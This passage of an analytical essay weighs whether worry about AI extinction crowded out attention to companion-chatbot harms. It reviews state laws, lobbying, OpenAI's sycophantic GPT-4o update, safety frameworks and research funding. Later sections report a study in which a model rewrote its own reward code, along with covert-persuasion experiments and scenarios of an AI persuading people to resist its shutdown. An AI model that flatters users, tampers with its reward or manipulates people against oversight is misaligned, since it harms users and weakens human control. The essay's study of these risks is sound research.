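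New York's law may help some adults by accident. Its ban applies to anyone whose age the company has not checked, so an adult who refuses to prove her age should also get the chatbot without flattery. The bill's text also covers much more than companion products. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) quotes its definition, which includes any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", with exemptions for narrow uses such as customer service. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) described the bill more narrowly in June, as covering companion products and not general assistants.

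A strict law can also take away something useful. Connecticut forbids companies to offer a child a companion that could foreseeably provide mental health services, with narrow exceptions, as Tech Policy Press' *What 12 state companion bot laws demand of AI providers* explains. The ban might protect a child from an app posing as a therapist, but it might also leave a child on a long waiting list for therapy with nobody to talk to.

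China has considered protecting adults as well as children. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for AI that imitates human personality and emotion. The rules would require a service to interrupt any user after two hours of continuous use, and a human to take over if the user talked explicitly about suicide. They would also forbid companies to make replacing people's social lives a design goal.

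Congress has done less than the states. Tech Times reported that the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors nationwide, had not passed by June 2026. By August, the House had passed a package of child-safety bills, and a Senate committee had advanced four bills on addictive design and chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called the House package "toothless".

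Regulators have also used older laws. The Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies about chatbots' effects on children, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults.

### What weakened the companion laws?

The public record points far more to lobbying than to warnings of extinction as a cause of weaker laws on AI companions. If the warnings had weakened these laws, there should be some trace of it, such as a bill's sponsor complaining that a colleague was too occupied with superintelligence to consider chatbots.

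In 2025 California's legislature passed a second, stricter bill on children's chatbots, AB 1064. Technology groups preferred SB 243, according to LexisNexis' *CA Policymakers Zero in on Chatbots* (2025). One reason was AB 1064's clause against companions that put agreeing with the user's beliefs above accuracy. In Tech Policy Press' *Inside the lobbying frenzy over California's AI companion bills*, Aodhan Downey of the industry group CCIA called such standards "subjective" and said they could bring a wave of lawsuits. Adam Kovacevich, whose lobby group Chamber of Progress receives money from Google, argued that almost any AI tool would fit the bill's definition of a companion.

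Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on the day he signed SB 243. He said AB 1064's restrictions were so broad that they might lead to a total ban on children using these products. He may have been right, but neither he nor the lobbyists needed to invoke superintelligence to oppose the bill. SB 243 had also become much narrower by then and had lost supporters.

Similar disputes followed in other states. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes clauses that some safety advocates regard as loopholes. In Hawaii, for example, a company must follow the rules on disclosure to children only if it has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. Arizona's rules cover only minors who hold an account, so a company could guess from a boy's messages about his maths homework that he was twelve and still escape the rules because he never registered. Chamber of Progress, whose members include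 OpenAI and Google, has also objected to such provisions, but on different grounds.

Companies have also fought laws aimed at catastrophic risks. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose Bores as its first target because of the RAISE Act. This counts against the theory that companies promote talk of extinction to keep regulators busy with rules that don't hurt them. Companies seem to resist strict rules of either kind and accept mild ones when they can't avoid regulation altogether.

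### What OpenAI's tests missed

The best evidence of neglect comes from OpenAI, which on 25 April 2025 released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. Users posted examples of the chatbot praising absurd business plans and encouraging people to stop taking medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, and on 2 May it published an unusually frank account of what had happened.

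Developers train a chatbot by scoring its replies and adjusting the model towards those that score well. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like replies that agree with them, so the new score rewarded agreement. It also weakened the effect of the main score, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI thought ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats could make the problem worse in some cases.

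Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, so the company had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the good results, and it went ahead. It later called this the wrong decision and said it had not fully recognized how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

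In the spring of 2025, OpenAI had tests that could block a release if a model might help somebody make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Its other blocking tests mostly concerned malicious users. A lonely man who wants ChatGPT to agree with him isn't malicious, and the harm to him builds up over many pleasant conversations. Companion harms like this could not formally stop a release.

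The distraction hypothesis would predict this, but we would expect the same if no one at OpenAI had ever worried about extinction, because users liked the flattering model and the company wanted them to come back. Anthropic's founders were preoccupied with catastrophic risk, yet its researchers had published tests for sycophancy in 2023. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that work on biological weapons used up the staff or computing power that such a test needed.

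### Scores and thresholds

In October 2025, two months after Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or about 1.2 million people if it had 800 million weekly users. OpenAI judged that its newest model responded as it should 97% of the time on a set of deliberately difficult conversations, up from 50% for the previous version.

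The jump from 50% to 97% within a few months suggests that the problem was fixable but had been neglected. It is less clear what the 97% means for users, since OpenAI wrote both the rules and the test.

AI companies address these dangers in two kinds of document. A *safety framework* sets out which capabilities would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger protections. A *system card* reports a particular model's results on various tests. Companion harms appear mainly in system cards. OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, at the end of 2025, included scores for emotional reliance. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, covered suicide, self-harm and sycophancy.

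The frameworks set a much higher threshold for harm. OpenAI's April 2025 version, published ten days before the sycophantic update, covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list and said it would address it through other policies. Anthropic's framework also concentrates on weapons and automated AI research.

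Google DeepMind came closest to including companion harms. In September 2025 it added "harmful manipulation" to its framework, meaning a model's power to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations. But the resulting harm must be on a severe scale. A companion that talked one girl out of seeing her friends would not qualify, though one that turned millions of voters against an election result might.

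An AI company can reasonably keep a separate plan for disasters that doesn't cover companion harms. The risk is that the company will stop a release only for the dangers in that plan. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the evidence was hard to quantify. Outsiders can read the scores in a system card, but they can't tell whether a bad score would have delayed the launch.

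By early 2026, Meta and Character.AI had instead stopped minors from using their chatbot characters, which did more to protect young teenagers than any score could. They acted under pressure from lawsuits and regulators, so this is weak evidence that they would have done so unprompted.

### Researchers who study both

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to an official scientific summary of AI's dangers. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, chairs it, and experts nominated by more than thirty countries advise on it. If people who fear catastrophe ignored the harms of AI companions, the report would probably leave them out.

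The 2026 edition's section on risks to human autonomy discusses AI companions alongside people's tendency to rely too heavily on AI for decisions. It notes that companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of increasing loneliness and less contact with other people. That is a fair summary of mixed evidence. The report treats the subject as one of eight main risks, along with cyberattacks and loss of control.

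The 2026 edition, which concentrates on newly emerging risks, dropped the 2025 edition's separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Critics like Hanna and Bender could reasonably call this crowding out of these present harms, but the same edition gave companions more space.

Britain's AI Security Institute is a similar case. The government created it in 2023, mainly out of concern about extreme risks, and in 2025 said that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Yet it collaborated on Kirk's month-long trials, which are among the best experiments on AI companions so far. Its December 2025 report on AI trends included a survey in which about a third of British participants had used AI for emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Researchers who test models for dangerous persuasion can use some of the same skills to test whether they make people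 dependent.

### Parents and the people who want to pause AI

The clearest example of the two camps working together is the October 2026 conference in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, where the Future of Life Institute was a partner. The AI Psychological Research Coalition, which grew out of conversations that began in September 2025, organized the event. SmarterArticles lists the coalition's founders as a University of North Carolina research centre, the Center for Humane Technology, the Human Change Foundation and Fairplay for Kids. The Future of Life Institute was not a founder, so it deserves only part of the credit.

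Chatterjee (2026), in *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health*, reported for NPR that psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups had come together for the conference. The organizers' release, *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (AI Psychological Research Coalition, 2026), describes a gathering of psychologists and civil society leaders. Turkle and Garcia spoke, and the participants agreed on seven areas for urgent research, including mental illness, attachment, "addictive-like" use and child development. Extinction was not on the list, so any attempt by the institute to steer psychologists towards superintelligence had little success.

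The Future of Life Institute had been building this alliance for some time. The preamble it wrote for a January 2026 meeting in New Orleans, in *Keep The Future Human* (2026), describes a "race to replace" in which AI first replaces people as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions", then in most jobs and decisions. In the preamble, chatbot friends are an early stage of the same process that ends with people losing control.

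*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) followed in March. Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign against superintelligence, endorsed it. So did the Blessed Mother Family Foundation, which Garcia founded after her son's death, along with teachers, actors and conservative family groups. A shared declaration commits each of them to very little, and they may disagree once they have to choose between age limits and audits of advanced models. But Garcia's foundation was willing to endorse the same declaration as groups whose warnings supposedly distract the public from cases like her son's.

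### Who pays for the research?

There is no good total for spending on companion harms, because funders don't report it as a category. A few figures give a sense of scale:

| Funder | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the work on catastrophic risk | Technical research on AI safety, 2025 | About $40 million, planned over five months |
| Ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur | AI's effects on democracy, work, education, culture and security, from 2025 | $500 million over five years |
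| OpenAI | Outside research on controlling advanced AI, 2026 | $7.5 million |
| OpenAI | Outside research on AI and mental health, from December 2025 | Up to $2 million |

The $500 million counts against the idea that fear of extinction has left too little money for present harms in general. But companions are not among its five themes, so it fits Pataranutaporn and Mahari's complaint that other present harms also draw attention away from companions.

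The two OpenAI grants make the most useful comparison because the same company offered both within a few months. OpenAI offered nearly four times as much for controlling advanced AI as for mental health. Concern about catastrophe may have diverted money from mental health, or the company may have funded mental health only because of the lawsuits. Neither grant includes what OpenAI spends on its own staff, which is probably much more.

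Open Philanthropy's donors chose to fund AI safety because they thought a catastrophe was possible. If they changed their minds, they would probably spend more on preventing pandemics or malaria, which they also fund, before they considered the harms of AI companions to lonely teenagers.

Whatever the cause, too little money does seem to go to research. In March 2026 the World Health Organization published recommendations from a workshop of more than thirty specialists, who wanted governments to treat the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern. Sameer Pujari, who leads the organization's work on AI, said that the pace of adoption "has far outstripped investment in understanding its impact on mental health". A paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry* that July described research on AI in mental health care as fragmented and lacking consistent standards. Long trials with heavy users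 could settle the biggest questions about companions, but they are expensive and, judging by the sums in the table, funders have not made them a priority.

### Has child safety replaced rules for the most advanced models?

Leicht feared that lawmakers would pass narrow child-safety measures and then lose interest in anything broader. If he was right, states with chatbot laws should be less likely to pass laws on catastrophic risk.

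State laws don't show that concern about catastrophe has diverted attention from companion harms. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) names eleven states that had chatbot laws in June 2026, and Hawaii became the twelfth in July. Two of the three states with catastrophe laws, California and New York, are among those twelve, compared with ten of the other 47 states (21%). The two kinds of law therefore tend to go together, but three states are far too few to prove anything. Three states chosen at random would include at least two with chatbot laws about one time in seven. California and New York also have large, busy legislatures that regulate technology of every kind, which may explain why they have both kinds of law.

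The order of events also counts against Leicht's argument. New York passed its first companion law in May 2025 and signed the RAISE Act seven months later. If the companion law had satisfied people, pressure for the RAISE Act should have faded.

Events in Washington also support his argument. In December 2025 President Trump told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many state AI laws, but not those on child safety. He made no such exception for laws on catastrophic risk. In February 2026 the White House opposed a Utah bill that would have required the most advanced developers to publish plans for both public safety and child protection, and the bill stalled. The House has so far passed a child-safety package but nothing comparable on catastrophic risk. A federal deal that protected children but overrode state laws on frontier AI would be very close to the trade Leicht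 warned about.

Concern for children has also helped protect frontier AI laws. In the spring of 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, then before California's legislature, told Axios (*California AI bill advances as moratorium looms*, 2025) that he couldn't think of anything "more irresponsible or stupid" than for Congress to pass the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee fought it partly to preserve her state's AI law, and also argued that it would let technology companies keep exploiting children. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Two frontier laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, might not exist if those senators had been thinking only about superintelligence.

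### Why the dates can't settle it

Extinction dominated the discussion of AI in 2023, when the United States had no companion laws. Governments turned away from the subject of extinction at the Paris summit in February 2025, and New York passed its first companion law three months later. This sequence is consistent with the view that warnings of extinction kept lawmakers from addressing companions' harms to children, but the timing alone does not establish it.

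Hochul signed S 9051 in the autumn of 2026 "amid growing warnings" about existential risk, as Levy puts it, and Newsom had signed the new California law the month before. The timing could suggest that fear of extinction makes politicians more willing to protect children, not less.

Both readings leave out other causes that changed at the same time. Far more teenagers were using chatbots in 2025 than in 2023. Garcia's lawsuit in October 2024 gave lawmakers a named child and a list of alleged design faults, and states then copied one another's bills. Axios' *Three state AI laws we're watching* (2025) reports that Padilla urged colleagues to support SB 243 after Adam Raine's parents sued. That is direct evidence of a cause unrelated to talk of extinction, although the bill had been under debate for months before the suit.

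The date a governor signs a law can be especially misleading. New York's legislature passed S 9051 in June 2026 with no votes against. Jacob Coxon's warning and the alarm that followed came in September, so they can't have influenced the vote. Hochul signed the bill in late October, days before an election in which she was a candidate.

Records of how lawmakers spent their time would be better evidence. A researcher could compare committee calendars before and after a surge of warnings, and check whether chatbot bills lost hearings to bills on advanced models or to unrelated bills, such as those on housing. Interviews could also help. In New York, Bores would be a sensible first person to interview, since he would know whether the months he spent on the RAISE Act delayed his work on children's chatbots.

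## Are companion harms and catastrophic risk parts of one problem?

Some researchers doubt that companion harms and catastrophic risk are separate problems. Some argue that the training that makes a companion flatter a lonely teenager is an early example of the failure that could lead to loss of control over AI. Others argue that many such harms could add up to a catastrophe, and others that an AI people trust could persuade them to give up control. If any of these links is strong, work on companions is also work on catastrophe, and the distraction hypothesis, which assumes that the two dangers compete for attention, matters much less.

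### From a thumbs-up to flattery

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want from it. Developers can't write that down as a formula, so they use people's judgements as a substitute. They show people pairs of replies to the same message and ask which is better. They then train a second program, called a preference model, on many thousands of these choices. It scores any reply by how much people would probably like it.

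This process can teach a chatbot to flatter users even though nobody involved asks for flattery. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has quarrelled with his brother over a loan and may skip their mother's birthday. One reply tells him he is right to protect himself, and another asks how his brother would describe the quarrel. If 55 out of 100 raters prefer the reply that takes his side, the preference model will score agreement slightly higher. Developers repeatedly adjust the chatbot towards higher scores, so even this slight preference can make it strongly inclined to agree with users.

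In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) criticize the assumption that users' immediate preferences are a good guide to what will benefit them over time. The man rates the reply before he knows whether he will regret missing the birthday. The problem is particularly bad with companions because comfort raises ratings immediately, while dependence may take months to develop. Denton and colleagues add that training is only one cause of such harms.

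In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025 for ones that could give users false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over their personal decisions. Claude classified the conversations, and the researchers checked its classifications against human ones on a smaller set. The most common severe problem was the risk of false beliefs, found in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). It arose mostly because Claude agreed with what the user already believed, for example that relatives were spying on him, and less often because Claude made something up.

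With moderate cases of all three kinds included, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in those about software. It was also higher among users who seemed attached to or dependent on Claude.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the problematic ones got a thumbs-up more often than average, even when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. Ratings fell below average when people had acted on Claude's words and regretted it, as some did after sending a message it had drafted ("it wasn't me"). A company that trained on these ratings alone would therefore reward many problematic conversations.

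Anthropic's own preference model did only slightly better than that. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to get Claude to undermine the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. This did not substantially change the share of bad replies, even when better ones were available. So on this test the training signal neither encouraged nor discouraged undermining the user's judgement. The study covers only Anthropic's product, and a companion app whose developers train it to prolong conversations could do much worse.

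### Is flattery a small case of losing control?

In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, a superintelligence is told to make as many paperclips as possible. Kasirzadeh (2024) retells it in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, where the machine might kill people so that they can't switch it off, or turn their bodies into paperclips. It would need no malice, because staying switched on and gathering resources are useful for almost any goal.

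A flattering companion does resemble the paperclip maximizer. Each is optimized for something easy to measure, approval or paperclips, instead of what people want, and can leave people worse off if it gets very good at producing it. The man with the loan, for example, rates his companion highly but loses his brother.

But the paperclip machine also makes plans and resists correction, and a chatbot can flatter people without doing either. ChatGPT did not resist when OpenAI began to withdraw its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

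In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether small cheats can lead to bigger ones. They trained a language model on a series of tasks at which it could cheat, starting with agreeing with users' politics and going on to falsifying a checklist. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. In 45 of 32,768 trials, it changed the code to raise its reward, although nobody had trained it to. A model without the earlier training never did this in 100,000 trials. This is some evidence for a common cause, but the behaviour was rare, and flattery was only the first of several kinds of cheating the model had learned.

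The two problems also differ when a companion does what its maker wants. A companion that acts hurt when the user says goodbye, and so keeps the user talking, may be serving the company's goal. Research that made AI systems more faithful to their makers' wishes would help with the paperclip machine, but it would make this companion better at keeping users talking. The conflict is between the user and the company, so better engineering won't resolve it.

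So the two problems share a cause mainly when chatbots flatter people in ways their developers did not intend. Companions are a useful test of whether a company can control its AI, because the mistakes are visible and the company can reverse them. If it can't stop a chatbot from flattering people, there is little reason to trust it with something far more capable. Success would be weaker evidence that it can be trusted, because a flattering chatbot doesn't hide its flattery from testers, whereas a superintelligence might hide its aims.

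### Could many small harms add up to a catastrophe?

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A *decisive* risk is an abrupt event such as a takeover by superintelligence. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Climate change builds up in a similar way, through activities such as car journeys that do no noticeable damage individually.

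Her illustration is set in 2040. Manipulation, insecure household devices, surveillance, mass unemployment and lost rights have already weakened the world when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer know whom to believe, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Companionship plays a tiny part in this story, as one of the jobs that personal assistants do.

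Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make the more modest claim that the systems that choose what people see on social media could be an *existential risk factor*. The philosopher Toby Ord, from whom they take the term, uses it for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or harder to respond to, without being one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that by promoting angry posts, social media systems divide the public, which can make politicians less willing to compromise and make it harder for people to act together in a pandemic. The paper came out a few months before ChatGPT, and its examples are social media and surveillance.

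*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because they can't run without people. A government that needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate them and listen to them. If AI does the work and the companies that own it pay the taxes from their profits, that reason weakens. People could gradually lose all influence over the institutions they live under, and eventually the means to feed themselves.

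They expect AI to take over companionship as well as jobs, because an AI system can offer limitless affection and patience, which few people get from their friends. They write that a world full of AI companions and advisers is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but that people in it would be much less able to steer their own culture.

These arguments suggest a path from companions to catastrophe, but the evidence covers only the first half of it:

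| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| 1. Many people rely on a companion for comfort and advice | Good for a minority of users |
| 2. They get less practice with people who disagree with them | Weak: a tiny effect on time spent with others, and an experiment on what people intended to do after a quarrel |
| 3. They let a chatbot judge other people and make decisions for them | Some: rare among Claude's conversations, but increasingly common among those that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, for unknown reasons |
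| 4. Communities get worse at agreeing on facts and settling disputes | None for companions, and disputed for social media |
| 5. Governments handle a pandemic, a threat of war or a dangerous AI system worse as a result | None for companions, though false stories about Covid vaccines are a rough parallel |
| 6. Society collapses for good, or people permanently lose their influence | None, because the scenarios are thought experiments |

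Some support for the third step comes from research on AI at work rather than AI companions. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive with AI but gradually lost some of their expertise. Judging a brother takes different skills from judging a tumour, but people can presumably get out of practice at both.

If each of the last five steps had an even chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five would be ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 3%. These numbers are invented, but a path made of plausible steps can be unlikely as a whole. Price, who argued that even small chances of disaster deserve scrutiny, would rightly reply that 3% is far too high to ignore. Companions wouldn't have to cause the collapse alone, since surveillance and unemployment could weaken society at the same time. But if companions are only a small part of the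 cause, making them safer would leave most of the danger in place.

The fourth step is especially doubtful. A social media company can push millions of people the same way by showing them one false story, whereas a million sycophantic companions, each agreeing with its own user, would push people in different directions. This might make a society harder to unite, or it might make little difference to politics.

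Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes how harms reinforce one another but leaves out the resistance that would slow them. People threatened by a technology organize against it, as English textile workers did when they broke power looms in 1811 and 1812. The objection fits companions well, because after a few widely reported deaths, twelve American states passed chatbot laws in little more than a year. But Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to spend money to shape laws and public opinion. The lobbying against California's stricter bill on children's chatbots shows that some already do, though neither the companies nor their opponents have clearly won so far.

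Jedlička thinks that attachment to AI could lead some people to defend it politically and others to rebel against it. OpenAI faced the first reaction when it replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025. Users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. It did not permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o sought this protection. But users can make a chatbot harder to switch off, which matters to anyone who relies on being able to switch off a dangerous system.

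### What could a trusted companion talk people into?

AI can already persuade people better than experts can in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, that compared AI systems with winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own subjects, researched them in advance and could win £1,000. The systems were also more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

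Their advantage seems to have come from supplying a lot of information quickly. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, experts could match it after coaching.

The field experiment by Velez and two colleagues, which tested ordinary use, gave a very different impression. In 2026 they built a chatbot much like ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly assigned people to three groups for eight more weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, but people in one of them also had a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly tried to change their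 minds.

The researchers then measured how many people would vote for or against a payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. The one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the covert arguments had a small but detectable effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

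The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. Four in ten people in its group never saw it mention the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. When it did, it typically used 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People also seemed to notice something, because they rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were a little less willing to keep using it.

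Neither study tested companions, and it isn't clear whether they would be more or less persuasive. People talk to a companion mostly about their own lives, so it might have even fewer chances to bring up economic policy. But it might also be more convincing because they trust it. In Velez's experiment, the covert arguments shifted the views of people who already trusted the chatbot by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for those who didn't, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A month with a helpful assistant also doesn't produce the kind of trust that leads someone to call a chatbot her closest friend.

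A companion may not need to persuade covertly, since open persuasion was the kind that worked. Friends tell each other whom they are voting for, and a user might well ask their companion. A company that wanted to sway elections could give its companions political opinions as part of their characters. If the 21-point effect carried over to companions, this would be a serious threat to democracy, but companion users, unlike the participants, can change the subject or leave.

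A companion has far more chances to influence private decisions, such as whether to forgive a friend, leave a husband or pay for a better subscription. Sharma and colleagues also found the most cause for concern in conversations about relationships. On current evidence, the influence of companions is a reason to worry mostly about their users, and only secondarily about elections.

The link to superintelligence is harder to judge. A system trying to escape control might need to persuade only one engineer with the right password, and an average effect across thousands of voters is weak evidence of how far the most persuadable person in a laboratory could be swayed. The system could also openly ask its users to oppose a shutdown, which some of GPT-4o's users did without being asked. A researcher could test a harmless version of this by having companions and an ordinary assistant each ask their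 users to sign a petition against replacing them, then comparing the share who sign.

### Reasons to keep the two problems apart

In a 2023 interview that Kasirzadeh cites, Geoffrey Hinton said his worries differed from those of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on biased AI, and that he considered hers less "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh wants to bring the two sets of concerns together, but there are several good reasons to keep them separate, at least for companions.

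Companion harms and catastrophic risk have different victims. Companions mainly harm their own users, who are often young or lonely, while a superintelligence could kill people who had never spoken to a chatbot. Families, doctors and courts can help companion users one at a time.

The evidence for the two dangers also differs, and treating them as one problem could lead people to misread it. Researchers can assign people to use a companion or pay them to stop, but they can't run a trial of extinction. If a long trial found companions harmless, that would be very weak evidence about whether anyone could control a superintelligence, but people who had heard that the two were one problem might still find it reassuring.

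There is also a danger of defining existential risk so broadly that it covers everything. The 2023 Scientific American essay *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think* calls AI an existential danger "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense". It argues that people who leave their judgements to machines will get worse at judging, and that humanity will survive with a poorer way of life. Its claim that AI can only carry out specific tasks is out of date. The distinction between philosophical and apocalyptic danger is still useful, because a poorer way of life is a real loss but not extinction or permanent collapse.

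The term "risk factor" is even easier to stretch. Almost anything that makes a society angrier, poorer or more distracted makes a catastrophe slightly more likely, so bad schools would count too. Kasirzadeh limits her scenario to harms that could significantly damage whole systems, but leaves open how to set the threshold at which they become critical. Anyone who calls AI companions an existential risk factor should therefore say roughly how much they add to the risk, but nobody has a good way to estimate this yet.

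Sewell Setzer's death would matter just as much if AI companions had no connection to human extinction. Campaigners who defend work on companions by pointing to the collapse of civilization may unintentionally suggest that a child's death isn't reason enough for that work.

### Which remedies would help with both?

For decisive existential risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control, like the international rules on nuclear weapons. For accumulative ones, Kasirzadeh recommends many separate bodies that each watch one part of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for trouble that could spread between banks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise places much of the work of addressing gradual loss of control after an AI system's release, in how a society adopts the system and supports people who lose their jobs.

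Specific remedies differ in how much they would do for each danger:

| Remedy | Harm from companions | Loss of control to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Age limits | Protect children if companies can check ages, but not adults | Almost no help |
| Design duties, such as bans on flattery and manipulative goodbyes | Direct help, though the terms are hard to define | Little help, except against attempts to win users' loyalty |
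| Liability | Compensates families and makes companies more careful | Encourages care beforehand, but no company could pay for a catastrophe and nobody could sue after extinction |
| Tests before release | Help if they cover long conversations and dependence | Help if they cover dangerous abilities that a model can't hide |
| Limits on what companies reward in training | Direct help against flattery and endless conversations | Some help, by pushing developers to find better measures of what people want |
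| Limits on training more capable models | Little help, since existing models are convincing enough | The most direct help, if governments can enforce them |

Testing models before release is the best candidate for reducing both companion harms and catastrophic risk, provided that companies have to hold back models that fail. Velez points out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could detect it by asking the same questions repeatedly and looking for changes. This would be harder with a companion, whose replies depend on months of remembered conversations. Auditors would have to invent users with long histories, such as a teenager who has stopped seeing her friends, and check whether the companion encourages her to see them or to stay at home. They could use the same invented users to test whether a more capable model tries to recruit people to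 its side.

Limiting what companies reward in training would address the shared cause most directly. A regulator could forbid them to train a companion to prolong conversations, or to use thumbs-up ratings without checking how users are doing some months later. This might be easier to enforce than a ban on flattery, because inspectors could examine the training records instead of arguing over whether a compliment was sincere. The rule would not prevent a superintelligence from learning to deceive its developers in some other way.

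Megan Garcia wants age limits, and Nate Soares wants a halt to superintelligence. These proposals have almost no overlap, so a legislature that took both dangers seriously would have to consider each proposal on its own merits, and might well pass both.
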